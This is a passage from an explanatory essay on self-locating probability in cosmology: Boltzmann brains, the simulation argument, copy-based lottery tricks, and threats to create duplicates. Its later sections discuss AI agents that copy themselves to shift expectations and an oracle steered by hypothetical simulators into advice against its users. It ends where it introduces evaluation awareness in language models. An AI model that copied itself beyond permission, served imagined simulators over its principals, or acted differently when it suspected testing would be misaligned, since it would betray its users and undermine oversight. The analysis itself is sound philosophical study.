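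Eliminating a measure on the basis of observation, as Bousso, Freivogel and Yang recommend, is ordinary learning only for an agent that began with some doubt about the measure. An agent whose only self-locating prior is the proper-time cutoff cannot shift its credence to another measure when it observes a background temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Bayes' rule instead lowers its credence in whatever physical theory, combined with that prior, made the reading so improbable. This one reading would make the agent practically certain that inflation is not eternal. An agent that accepts eternal inflation, but gives the proper-time cutoff a credence of 99.9999% and the scale-factor cutoff the remaining one in a million, would switch to the scale-factor cutoff after the same reading. The reading favors the scale-factor cutoff by a factor of 10 to the power 10⁵⁶, which far outweighs prior odds of a million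 to one against it.

When a model of eternal inflation conflicts with observation, cosmologists still have to decide whether the problem lies in the physics or in the measure used to weight observers. Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025), in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*, studied a popular class of models in which inflation also produces small black holes, which might make up the dark matter. They found that in typical models of this class, inflation continues eternally inside some of the black holes. The space outside looks like our universe, while the space inside keeps producing new regions, which have infinitely more total volume and are mostly far more uneven than the sky we see. The models conflict with observation if we weight observers by volume, but otherwise they survive.

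Tomberg and Dimopoulos leave open whether to weight by volume, partly because rejecting the weighting has drawbacks too. It would mean giving up a standard argument that inflation needs no special starting conditions because inflating regions, however rare at first, come to dominate the volume. Tomberg and Dimopoulos write that the measure problem "has not been fully solved", although most approaches to it lead to similar conclusions, and Janssen still called it unsolved in June 2026.

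Philosophers have begun to question the principle of indifference behind the counting. *Against Self-Location* (2024) draws on Bertrand's paradox to argue that rationality does not require indifference, which may undermine some reasoning about multiverses. In the paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length is 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how one picks the chord. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines priors that deliberately favour some locations over others. Such priors help avoid sceptical conclusions, but they create puzzles about deferring to known chances and about reflection, the principle that one's credence now should match the credence one expects to have later. The sleeper faces both puzzles, because he knows the coin is fair and goes to bed 50% confident of a short nap, yet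 expects to wake up 90% confident of one.

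## Boltzmann brains and beliefs that undermine their own evidence

Under the proper-time cutoff, almost all observers live in very young regions. Very old regions cause a separate problem, even without eternal inflation. If our own universe lasts long enough, random fluctuations in its empty space will eventually form observers, including some with exactly the memories a given person has now. Someone who accepts the physics behind this prediction has to ask whether she is one of these observers. If she is, her memories of learning the physics are false, and she no longer has a reason to accept it.

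### How fluctuations produce observers

The entropy of a system measures how many microscopic arrangements of its parts would look the same from outside. The second law of thermodynamics, that entropy does not fall in a closed system, is probabilistic. Particles moving at random nearly always end up in a high-entropy state, because far more arrangements have high entropy than low. But a fall in entropy of size ΔS has a probability proportional to e^(−ΔS), which is tiny for large ΔS but never zero.

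*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) traces the problem to the 1890s, when Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy, and that our ordered part of it might be a rare fluctuation. In 1931 Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw. Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, so if a fluctuation produced us, we should find no more order around us than our existence requires. A lone brain requires much less order than a galaxy, so nearly all observers in Boltzmann's universe would be lone brains surrounded by disorder.

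The idea came back once astronomers knew that the cosmological constant is not zero. If it stays at its present value, matter will thin out until almost nothing is left, but space will stay about 10⁻²⁹ degrees above absolute zero because the horizon beyond which no signal can reach us gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does. Carroll models this radiation as a gas and estimates that, to form a brain, its entropy must fall by roughly the brain's mass-energy divided by the temperature. For a minimal brain of about one gram, this is 10⁶⁶. The rate of such fluctuations is then about e^(−10⁶⁶), and the problem arises only if the universe lasts much longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁶ years. Measuring in seconds instead of years, or changing what exactly counts as a brain, barely alters the exponent.

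Carroll compares two model universes, each the size of our observable universe. One lasts about as long as ours has so far. The other lasts for the recurrence time, which is how long a system with our horizon's entropy would take to return to an earlier state. Ordinary observers all live in the aftermath of the big bang, so their number is the same in both. Carroll puts that number between the number of humans who have ever lived and 10¹⁰⁰ per star.

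| Lifetime of the universe | Ordinary observers | Fluctuated observers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ seconds | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | practically none |
| e^(10¹²²) seconds | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | about e^(10¹²²) |

The rarity of each fluctuation does not visibly change the last figure, since 10¹²² minus 10⁶⁶ is still about 10¹²². By the same formula, a fluctuation with the mass of the Earth requires entropy to fall by about 10⁹⁴, so the long-lived universe would also contain about e^(10¹²²) of those. Janssen makes the same comparison within a single pocket universe and finds a few ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains.

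The memories of a fluctuated observer have no connection with the past. In ordinary life, a photograph of a birthday party matches the party because the party caused the photograph. A fluctuation that produces the photograph alone is far more common than one that produces the party first, so a fluctuated photograph almost certainly shows something that never happened. Evolution makes brains much more easily than fluctuations do, but only on a planet already far from equilibrium. Starting from equilibrium, a fluctuation is far less likely to produce such a planet than a single brain.

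### From the count to the sceptical conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. The cosmology is true. The universe lasts long enough, and its empty space fluctuates.
2. In such a universe, fluctuated observers vastly outnumber ordinary ones.
3. Many fluctuated observers share my exact present state, and few or no other ordinary observers do.
4. I should give equal credence to being any of the observers who share my state.
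5. So I am probably a fluctuated observer.

The first premise fails if empty space is unstable and decays soon enough. Bubbles of a different vacuum would have to form about once per visible universe every ten billion years. At a much lower rate, our vacuum would expand faster than it decayed, as in eternal inflation, and the fluctuations would continue forever. Carroll notes that the measured properties of the Higgs boson allow a decay this fast. He adds that even then, the chance of a bubble reaching the Earth in a given century would be only one in 100 million.

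Physicists still test new cosmological models by checking whether ordinary observers would outnumber Boltzmann brains. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) examines a universe that oscillates forever, and requires the period to be short enough to meet this condition. A period of e^(10¹²²) would be far too long.

The second premise depends on an unsettled question in quantum mechanics, which Carroll calls "murky". He and two colleagues argued that the final vacuum is a stationary state, in which nothing ever changes. A detector placed in it would register particles, but there are no detectors, so no brains form. Seth Lloyd, a critic, showed that the same state can be described as a set of histories in which all sorts of things happen. If appearing in such a history is enough for something to be real, almost any universe would contain Boltzmann brains. And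 if the complete theory allows only a finite number of independent quantum states, the universe can never settle permanently, and the fluctuations return.

*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) challenges the second premise in another way. The usual argument is that many more possible states of the universe contain isolated brains than brains on planets. Gravity changes how much weight each state should get, and the paper argues that this makes brains much more likely in star systems than in fluctuations of the smooth early universe. This weakens any argument based only on counting states, but Carroll's fluctuations happen in the distant future, when there are no stars.

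Our detailed knowledge of our surroundings, including our bodies and the radiation our telescopes detect from the big bang, does not defeat the third premise. In a universe dominated by fluctuations, the fluctuated observers who have any given evidence far outnumber the ordinary observers who have it. Carroll illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which a sceptical scientist checks the radiation again a second later and finds it still there. A fluctuation should have dissolved by then, but in such a universe most observers who remember making both checks are fluctuations that formed with those memories.

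The premise also assumes that a fluctuated brain with the same internal physical state as mine has the same experiences. Philosophers call this phenomenal internalism. Pittard points out in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that anyone who denies it must suppose that experience depends directly on a brain's history or surroundings. There is less to dispute for a computer program, since two machines can hold identical data whether or not either has experiences.

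### Whether we should assume that we are typical

Many cosmologists instead conclude from the count that we don't live in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, because a typical observer there would be a lone brain and we are not lone brains. This argument uses SSA with all observers in the reference class. On Carroll's figures, it gives our data a likelihood of about e^(−10¹²²) in the long-lived universe and about 1 in the short-lived one. SIA cancels this penalty, so the two rules disagree about whether we live in the long-lived universe. But if we do, both give the equal split that the fourth premise requires.

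Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject the cosmologists' argument because nobody selected us at random. They compare two theories, one implying that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and the other that none do. Carroll puts the number of Jovians in the first theory at 10¹². If we were equally likely to be any intelligent being in the solar system, the chance of being human would be below 1% on the first theory and 100% on the second, so merely being human would make Jovians very improbable. Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd because we have not looked for Jovians, so their number cannot affect how probable our data are.

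Page's *Typicality Defended* (2007) replies that a theory should assign probabilities to all possible results of an observation, and that these should add up to 1. The probabilities that each result occurs *somewhere* don't add up to 1, because in a large enough universe they are all close to 1. Page grants that a theory that makes us atypical may still be true if its prior is high enough.

The Jovian example doesn't apply to the fourth premise, however, because Jovians have different data from ours. Hartle and Srednicki accept that observers with exactly our data do matter, including any that formed by fluctuation. They address that case in *Science in a Very Large Universe* (Srednicki and Hartle, 2009), which introduces a "xerographic distribution", a rule that assigns each copy of our data a probability ξ of being us. No physical theory T supplies this rule, because a theory describes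 the universe without identifying which copy is us. Predictions require both T and ξ, so scientists test the pair (T, ξ). The probability that we will see a given result next is the sum, over all the copies, of ξ for that copy times the probability that it sees the result.

Suppose T is a cosmology dominated by Boltzmann brains. If ξ is uniform, we are almost certainly fluctuations, so our next observation should be noise, unrelated to anything we remember. If ξ is zero except near the big bang, our next observation should fit our past ones. Someone who starts with equal credence in the two rules and then sees an orderly world for another second should give up the uniform rule. Srednicki and Hartle claim that assuming we are not Boltzmann brains makes successful predictions, but they don't claim to know that we are not.

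This also answers part of the objection from Bousso and colleagues that experiments would be pointless if we asked only whether someone, somewhere, gets our result. A physicist can assume both that she is not a fluctuation and that her laboratory is typical of laboratories with ordinary histories.

But the test is weaker than it looks, because it favors rules that already contain the data. In a model from the same paper, a universe goes through a series of cycles, some red and some blue, and we see red. Suppose one cycle in a hundred is red and each cycle contains an observer. The chance that we see red is 1% under a rule that we could be any observer, and 100% under a rule that we could only be an observer who sees red. The second rule wins easily, but only "trivially", as Srednicki and Hartle remark, because it assumes that we see red. The rule that places us near the big bang has a similar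 advantage.

Carroll complains that such a rule sorts observers by a fact that none of them can check, and that adopting it because we prefer the answer "seems like cheating". Also, by the time the second observation comes in, the prediction is only a memory, and most observers with that memory are fluctuations that never made a prediction. The test therefore persuades only someone who already trusts her memory. It is best to treat Srednicki and Hartle's rule as a self-locating prior of the kind Dorr and Arntzenius describe. It is coherent and useful, but experiments alone can't establish it.

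Other philosophers have attacked the fourth premise directly. Pittard reports an argument by Dogramaci and Schoenfield that indifference has an absurd consequence. Suppose someone knows she is an ordinary observer with reliable senses. If indifference is correct, they argue, no evidence could make her more than 50% confident that the vast majority of observers with her evidence are Boltzmann brains.

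Pittard uses an imaginary machine to find the error. The machine samples 1,000 observers and displays how many are fluctuations. Suppose ordinary observers outnumber fluctuated ones by 1,000 to 1. An ordinary observer with reliable perception has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰⁰ of seeing the machine display "1,000". A fluctuated observer who seems to see the machine has about one chance in 1,001, because the number it seems to see is random. Among observers who see "1,000", fluctuations therefore outnumber ordinary observers by a factor of about 10²⁹⁹⁴, even though fluctuations are rare overall. Dogramaci and Schoenfield's objection to indifference fails because it assumes that "most observers *with this evidence* are fluctuations" is always improbable, and Pittard's case is a counterexample.

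### Cognitive instability

Carroll accepts the first four steps for anyone who believes the cosmology, but he thinks nobody should believe it, because such theories are cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If I am a fluctuation, everything I think I know about physics came into my head by chance, including the cosmology and the calculation that led me to this conclusion. In Carroll's words, these theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

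He doesn't say that this makes them false. We might be fluctuations, and no observation could count strongly against that possibility, because our impression of having made the observation might itself be a fluctuation. He recommends setting the prior for any such cosmology at or very near zero, because it is unreasonable to give much credence to a theory that would leave us no justification for believing anything. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the theories are unstable but thinks that ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules them out, so no special principle is needed.

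*Realism about the external world* (2026) observes that, if Carroll is right, physicists could reject cosmological models that agree with every experiment. That is a strong conclusion for an argument that contains no new data. Our need to trust our memories has no bearing on how long the vacuum lasts. Also, no amount of evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. Carroll might reply that such evidence would be worthless anyway, but that is true only if the fourth premise is true.

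### Why instability does not show which premise is false

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, put the instability into a few lines of probability theory. Let R be the claim that our scientific records are reliable and B the claim that we are Boltzmann brains. The unstable reasoning combines three beliefs:

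- P(B | R) is close to 1, because reliable records support the physics, and the physics implies that we are probably fluctuations.
- P(R | B) is close to 0, because the records of a fluctuation are random.
- P(R) is close to 1, because we trust our records.

Bayes' theorem gives P(R) / P(B) = P(R | B) / P(B | R). If P(B | R) is 0.99 and P(R | B) is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.01. Since P(B) cannot exceed 1, P(R) can be at most about 1%, which contradicts the third belief. We must give up at least one of the three beliefs, but the equation doesn't show which. A sceptic can keep the first two and stop trusting the records. Then B is about a hundred times as probable as R, so the instability does not refute B.

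Wolpert and his colleagues also argue that if a set of premises implies a conclusion that contradicts them, the fault lies in the premises. Strictly speaking, the contradiction would show that the laws of physics are wrong and leave open whether we are Boltzmann brains.

They think the first belief rests on a hidden choice. The standard laws treat the two directions of time alike, so they imply only that entropy follows a certain kind of random process. To calculate its past or future, we have to fix its value at some moment, and the laws don't specify which moment. If we fix only today's low value, entropy almost certainly rises in both directions, so the past was more disordered than the present and our records are false. If we fix only a low value at the big bang, we get the ordinary second law and a normal history. Philosophers call the second choice the past hypothesis.

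Wolpert and colleagues argue that a good Bayesian should use all the data she considers reliable, including the present entropy and the astronomical evidence of a low-entropy big bang. Fixing the entropy at both times rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. If she doesn't consider her records reliable, she has no grounds for believing the physical laws that the sceptical argument relies on.

But our justification for trusting records is itself circular. A footprint on a beach is evidence of a walker only because the beach was smooth before, and a smooth beach is less probable than one with random marks. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* attributes this point to the physicist von Weizsäcker, who held that improbable states count as records only if still less probable ones came first. So we rely on the second law when we trust our records, and our evidence for the second law consists of records.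 Wolpert and his colleagues conclude that the second law and the Boltzmann brain hypothesis are "equally legitimate (or not)" as far as this reasoning goes. We have to start by trusting some records without a justification from physics.

They also describe a sceptical hypothesis that is stable. Suppose the universe fluctuated to its lowest entropy in the year 1000 and has followed the second law ever since. Every physics experiment of the last thousand years really took place, so our evidence for the laws is sound, but any apparent trace of ancient Rome arose by chance. Someone who believes this doesn't undermine her own reasons for believing it, so Carroll's principle gives her no reason to reject it. She could reject it by counting fluctuations, because those that contain the whole medieval world are far rarer than those that contain only her brain. But the same count makes it likely that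 she *is* only a brain, which is the unstable hypothesis again.

### If the evidence for the cosmology kept growing

Pittard agrees that nobody should conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain, but he thinks a sceptical problem remains. Someone might read many reports that cosmologists agree on a well-tested theory, and that the theory implies that the overwhelming majority of observers are Boltzmann brains. There are three possibilities. The implication may be true, but if indifference is correct, she can't believe it without undermining her reasons for believing it. The scientists may have made an honest mistake. Or the reports may not be what they seem, because she is dreaming, is the target of a hoax, or lives in a deceptive simulation.

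As the apparent evidence becomes stronger, an honest mistake becomes less plausible and the third possibility more plausible. Pittard compares this to a man who collects 100 coins from fountains, sofas and shops, walks into the woods and tosses each one once, and they all land tails. The chance of this with fair coins is about one in 10³⁰. The man might reasonably suspect that he is dreaming, even if his prior for that was very low. If his prior for dreaming this result was one in 10¹⁵, that is still 10¹⁵ times his prior for tossing it.

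This reasoning can therefore lead a reader to distrust her senses without thinking she is probably a Boltzmann brain. Pittard concedes that the present evidence is far too weak for this, since cosmology is unsettled and its leading model may be wrong. The argument would need evidence as strong as our evidence that there are many galaxies. Our observations cover 14 billion years, and it is hard to see how they could support a claim this strongly about the next 10 to the power 10⁶⁶ years unless a well-confirmed fundamental theory implied it.

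### An artificial agent that doubts its logs

Wolpert and his colleagues include computer memories among the records whose reliability is in question. Suppose an AI system knows about its past only through stored logs and has learned its physics from an archive of papers. It accepts a cosmology dominated by fluctuations, considers itself equally likely to be any of the machines with its exact memory contents, and becomes 99% confident that it is a fluctuation. It then has to treat its logs as random. A valid digital signature doesn't help, because a fluctuation can include the signature along with the log. Asking another server for a copy doesn't help either, because the answer becomes one more item in memory. The archive is also a record, so the system loses its grounds for believing the physics, and therefore its reason for doubting the logs.

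What happens next depends on how the system stores its beliefs. If it revises one belief at a time, it may repeatedly regain and lose its trust in the archive. This can't happen if it has a single probability distribution over cosmologies, locations and the reliability of its records, because no such distribution contains all three of the incompatible beliefs. The system will instead settle on one answer, which depends largely on how much prior probability its designers gave to reliable records.

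An agent that wrongly concluded it was a Boltzmann brain would make bad decisions. Suppose that making a backup lowers utility by 1 unit now and raises it by 50 units next week. An agent that is 99% sure it will dissolve within seconds values the backup at 0.01 × 50 − 1 = −0.5 units, and skips it. One reply is that systems formed by random fluctuations can't affect anything, so an agent can ignore them when it acts. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that an agent with a universal prior would take itself for an ordinary observer in any case.

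Pittard's version of the problem is a more practical concern for software than for people. A person needs an elaborate story to explain how hundreds of physics papers could be fake, but an AI system's operators, or an intruder, can put anything in its archive. If the system finds overwhelming evidence there for a cosmology it can't coherently believe, the most likely explanation may be that someone has edited its files or is testing it.

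## How copies and simulations change the count

Physics fixes how many observers random fluctuations produce, but anyone with a program's files and a spare machine can change how many copies of the program exist. An agent with permission to start new instances can choose how many copies of itself to run, and an outsider who obtains its files can run a million simulations of it without telling it. Agents can therefore set n(O), the count that both SSA and SIA depend on, and can do so to influence what another agent believes.

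### An agent that doubles every hour

Suppose a software agent copies itself every hour, and every copy does the same. There are two instances after one hour, four after two and about a trillion after forty. Each doubling adds as many instances as already exist, so just after any doubling, half of all instances are under an hour old. A copy starts with all the original's memories, so an instance can't tell from memory how old it is. If it knows only this set-up, by indifference it should be 50% confident that it started within the last hour.

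The youngness paradox comes from the same arithmetic. Wherever we put the cutoff, instances of any given age outnumber those d hours older by a factor of 2^d, just as young regions outnumber regions older by d by a factor of exp(3Hd).

The doubling agent's problem is much less serious because its prediction is true. Half of the instances that look up their start time will find that they are under an hour old, whereas the proper-time cutoff predicted a hotter sky than the one we measure. The agent's prior also takes far less evidence to overcome. Instances a full day older are rarer by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, so 24 bits of evidence, which fit in three characters of a log file, bring the odds back to even. Someone who believed in the proper-time cutoff would need about 10⁶⁰ bits.

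The doubling also has to stop when the hardware runs out, so the whole history is finite and we can count it without a cutoff. Suppose it stops at hour 40 and all the instances run for another week. Of all the hours the instances run, only one in 169, about 0.6%, belongs to an instance under an hour old. We got one half earlier because we stopped counting while the population was still growing. An agent that copies itself can therefore do this count with a decent estimate of how long the copying will go on, without the measure a cosmologist needs.

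The order of copying may matter as well as the number of copies. In an essay on survival and personal identity, Miller and Turchin compare ten copies made at once with ten made in a chain, each from the one before. When the copies are made at once, each gets a probability of one tenth. In the chain, someone who thinks of herself as following a path through the copyings faces an even chance at each one, so her probability of ending up as the last copy is 1 in 1,024. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* describes a person copied 99 times in a row. Multiplying the even chances gives a probability of 0.5⁹⁹, about 10⁻³⁰, that he is still the original, but simply counting the 100 people at the end gives 1%. An objector in the same discussion thinks the multiplication is a mistake and would expect a 50% chance, after the last copying, of being told that he is a copy.

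For the agent that doubles every hour, following paths and counting instances give the same probabilities, because every instance splits every time. When the two methods disagree, indifference supports counting instances, since it depends only on which situations the agent can't tell apart. That seems right for software. Two data centres might hold identical sets of 100 files that engineers copied in different orders, and an instance could find nothing in its own data that reflected the order. Miller and Turchin concede that anyone who follows paths instead has to accept a hidden variable in self-locating probabilities.

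### Winning a lottery by copying

If an agent's expectations follow the number of its copies, it can apparently change what it should expect by making copies at the right moment. Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) describes using this to win a lottery. A conscious program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, in which every ticket wins in some branch of reality, and suspends itself before the draw. If the ticket wins, its computer makes a trillion copies, runs them for ten seconds so they can see the result, and merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, a single instance wakes up.

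The chance of winning is one in a billion, but winning would mean a trillion copies of the program. Weighted by copies, winning counts for a trillion times one billionth, or 1,000, against about 1 for losing. So the program should be 99.9% confident that it will wake to see that it has won. Merging the copies doesn't seem to lower that confidence, because a program can't tell how many processors it is running on.

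Yudkowsky considers several responses and dislikes them all. One is to accept that the trick works, so a program can use a little extra computing power to send its own experience into the branches it prefers, without anyone else being able to detect it. Bostrom suggested to him that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But anyone who has won at five seconds has still won at fifteen, so if the probability of having won at five seconds is 99.9%, the probability of having won at fifteen can't be one in a billion. The sleeper in Guth and Vanchurin's experiment is in a similar position.

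A more radical response is to deny that anyone can meaningfully expect to be themselves in five seconds rather than, say, Britney Spears. Yudkowsky doubts that a selfish person who accepted this could jump off a cliff without fear. One could also deny that a trillion identical copies count for more than one. He objects that this brings back the Boltzmann brain problem, since a large enough universe contains at least one copy of every experience, and ordinary experiences would no longer count for more by having more copies. This response may also fail to stop the trick, because the copies could each look at a slightly different scene and then forget the difference before they merge.

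Quantum mechanics doesn't have this problem. When a quantum system branches, the branches divide the original's measure among them, and when they merge, their measures add up to the same total, so branching a trillion times doesn't increase it. Yudkowsky could not find a corresponding rule for programs, whose owners can add or remove processors whenever they like.

*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) approaches the puzzle through what the copies value. It considers an agent that cares about the average welfare of its copies after it is gone. This agent wouldn't give up one chocolate bar now so that a single copy gets two if the ticket wins, because that copy is one among a trillion in a very unlikely outcome. Making more copies doesn't raise the average, so the agent has no reason to attempt the trick. An agent that cares about the total welfare of its copies would create as many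 winning copies as it could.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes someone who will be tortured in an hour and could spend that hour making copies of himself that won't be. If he acts to reduce how much torture he expects, he should make as many copies as he can, even though this does nothing to prevent the torture. This matters to designers because a machine built to bring about whatever makes it expect good news could likewise copy itself instead of preventing a bad outcome. The commenter had worked on such puzzles since 1997 and eventually decided that expectations of this kind should play no part in how agents that can copy and merge make decisions.

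### The simulation argument

In these cases an agent, or its owner, chooses its own copies. Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, concerns copies that somebody else may already have made. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to become technologically mature, N the average number of simulations of their ancestors that such civilisations run, and H the average number of people who live before a civilisation matures. N is an average over all mature civilisations, including those that run none. If each simulation contains as many people as a real history, then the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

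f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H) = (f_P × N) / (f_P × N + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred matures (f_P = 0.01) and mature civilisations run 1,000 simulations on average (N = 1,000), then f_sim, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations, is 10/11, or 91%. f_sim is small only if f_P × N is small. So either almost no civilisation matures, or those that do run almost no such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

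To apply the formula to us, Bostrom adds a principle of indifference. If someone knows that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and has no other information about whether she is one of them, her credence that she is simulated should be x. In symbols, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

Carlsmith restates the result as high confidence that either we are simulated or simulated people do not greatly outnumber others of the relevant type. He prefers versions of the argument that need no empirical premises, such as estimates of advanced civilisations' computing power. Versions that rely on those estimates could undermine some of their own evidence, much as a Boltzmann brain cosmology does. We estimate that computing power from the physics we observe, but if we live in a simulation, the world running it may have different physics.

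The choice between SSA and SIA also matters here, because nobody knows f_sim. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one without simulations and one with 1,000 simulated people for every real one, and nobody can tell whether she is real or simulated. With a reference class of everyone in that position, SSA leaves the worlds at even odds, so a person's credence that she is simulated is just under 50%. Under SIA, the world with simulations gets 1,001 times as much weight, and her credence is 99.8%. Bostrom's three-way conclusion holds in either case, but SIA strongly favours the third option.

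Bostrom's principle is broader than Elga's because it also covers people with different lives and memories, as long as nothing in those memories indicates who is simulated. So objections to Elga's principle also apply to Bostrom's, sometimes with more force.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles like this confuse risk with uncertainty. He doubts that the duplicated sleeper Al should be given a precise credence, and the same doubt applies to a figure of exactly 91% here. He adds that such principles tend to give incoherent answers in paradoxical cases. The simulation argument can easily produce such a case. If there were 1,000 one-day simulations for every real life of eighty years, 99.9% of people would be simulated, but only about 3% of the days lived would be. Indifference alone doesn't settle whether to count people or days.

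Weatherson also sees problems with Elga's concept of evidence. One familiar worry of this kind is that a person who sees a real tree has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even though the two experiences feel the same. That claim is harder to defend for a program, which has only its data to go on. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, instead argues that Elga's derivation relies on the same mistake as sticking with one's first door in the Monty Hall problem, where the host knows where the prize is and opens a losing door.

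These objections count against an exact figure more than against taking the possibility seriously. Elga repeats Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats and notices that they are all receiving input from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". We can reasonably give very little credence to the idea that everything we see is an illusion. The maintenance man can't dismiss the possibility that he is one of the brains in the same way, because he already believes the room is full of brains in the same mental state as him. He needs a reason to stay confident that he isn't one of them, and he can't rely on his memories because the brains have the same ones.

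### Threats to make copies

In Elga's story of Dr. Evil, the Philosophy Defense Force deliberately makes Dr. Evil uncertain who he is by telling him that it has created a duplicate of him and is threatening to torture it. His memories are still good evidence about Dr. Evil's childhood and plans, but no longer about whether *he* is Dr. Evil.

Elga points out that he could have protected himself in advance by installing 300 brains in vats in his base, all in his own state of mind and all facing torture if they ever surrendered. When the message arrived, there would be 302 candidates for who he was. His credence in being the Force's duplicate would be 1/302, against 300/302 for being one of his own brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and he could then add millions of brains. The side with more computing power would win, whatever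 the merits of its cause. Elga admits that it makes him uncomfortable to think that the fate of the Earth could depend on "this kind of brain race".

Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. Most people who receive a threat can't be sure it is true, so what they should believe depends heavily on the rule for weighing worlds. Suppose an agent assigns a 10% probability to a message's claim that N duplicates of the agent are reading the same words.

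| Duplicates claimed | Credence in being a duplicate under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99% |

The reference class for SSA here is everyone reading the message, and SSA's figure can never exceed the 10% probability that the agent gives to the message being true. SIA has no such limit, so a sender with no duplicates could succeed by claiming a large enough number of them, unless the agent's trust in the message falls at least as fast as the number rises. Such a message would be a practical version of Carlsmith's worry about invented hypotheses that fill the universe with copies of oneself.

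### The oracle and the war

In anthropic capture, an agent may come under someone's influence without hearing from them, merely by working out that they probably exist. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, explains this with a story. Humans have built a superintelligent oracle that always honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation is making territorial demands, and the humans ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. The demands are unjust and, by any normal calculation, the humans would win the war, but the oracle advises them to give in.

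The oracle's reasoning starts from the simulation argument. Simulating only the oracle and its observations takes very little compute, so there could be millions of simulated decisions for each real one of this importance. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

A natural motive for running such a simulation would be to influence oracles in base reality, the world that is not itself a simulation. If those oracles come to believe that they are probably in such simulations, their predictions will depend on what the simulators do, and so will the decisions of the civilisations that rely on them. This is the most speculative inference in the chain, and whether it holds depends partly on whether oracles make it. If no oracle in base reality reasoned this way, there would be no point in running the simulations.

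Next the oracle tries to guess what the simulators want by estimating which values are common among civilisations. It finds that the aliens' values are more typical than the humans', so the simulators more likely favour the aliens. To influence real oracles, simulators who favour the aliens would show a simulated oracle a president who disapproves if it recommends war and approves if it recommends giving in.

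Suppose the normal chance of approval is 80% after a war and 20% after giving in, and let p be the oracle's credence that it is in a simulation run in the aliens' favour. The oracle then forecasts a chance of approval of 0.8 × (1 − p) for war and 0.2 × (1 − p) + p for giving in, so the forecast favours giving in once p exceeds 37.5%. Even if only 60% of the simulators favoured the aliens and the other 40% favoured the humans, the forecast would still flip once the oracle was more than 75% sure that it was in a simulation of either kind. With millions of simulations for every real decision, it would be far surer than that.

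The oracle never lies and has no goal of its own. Matolcsi adds that all possible simulators would share an interest in getting the humans to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them. If the oracle used a universal prior, simulators could also gain weight by having short programs instead of large numbers.

In the story, a farmer on the border protests as the aliens take his planet, asking why anybody would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail if they only wanted to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument from the farmer's point of view, if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him.

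Both are reasoning correctly. Suppose they also agree that there is one base reality, one full simulation of its inhabitants, and a million simulations of the oracle alone.

| | Oracles with this oracle's evidence | Farmers with this farmer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base reality | 1 | 1 |
| Full simulation | 1 | 1 |
| Simulations of the oracle alone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Credence in being simulated | 99.9999% | 50% |

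The farmer can't settle his disagreement with the oracle by sharing his evidence, as two honest people who agree about the world normally could. His evidence is his whole life, but only a sentence of it reaches the oracle, and a simulator could easily have made that sentence up. The oracle's forecasts are accurate when averaged over all its instances, but they are wrong in base reality, where its advice decides what happens to a whole civilisation. The farmer could consistently accept that the oracle is right about its own odds and still reject its advice.

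An oracle built to take the humans' existence for granted would share the farmer's odds, but Matolcsi thinks it would still be easy to exploit. Simulating everybody on one planet might take few resources compared with what a simulator could gain by steering the future of an entire universe, so there could be many full simulations too. He proposes weighting each possibility by how much the decision matters there, instead of asking for probabilities alone.

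He also says that this probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term, since relying on an oracle would be dangerous for more ordinary reasons. The chain of guesses about simulators' motives is a reason for that modesty. But the difference between the oracle and the farmer doesn't depend on those guesses, and it can arise whenever someone can copy an adviser more easily than the people it advises.

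### Language models that judge whether they are in a test

Today's language models face a small, practical version of the question. A developer may run the same model on real work and on thousands of invented scenarios, and the model has to judge from the text it is given whether its situation is real or invented. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

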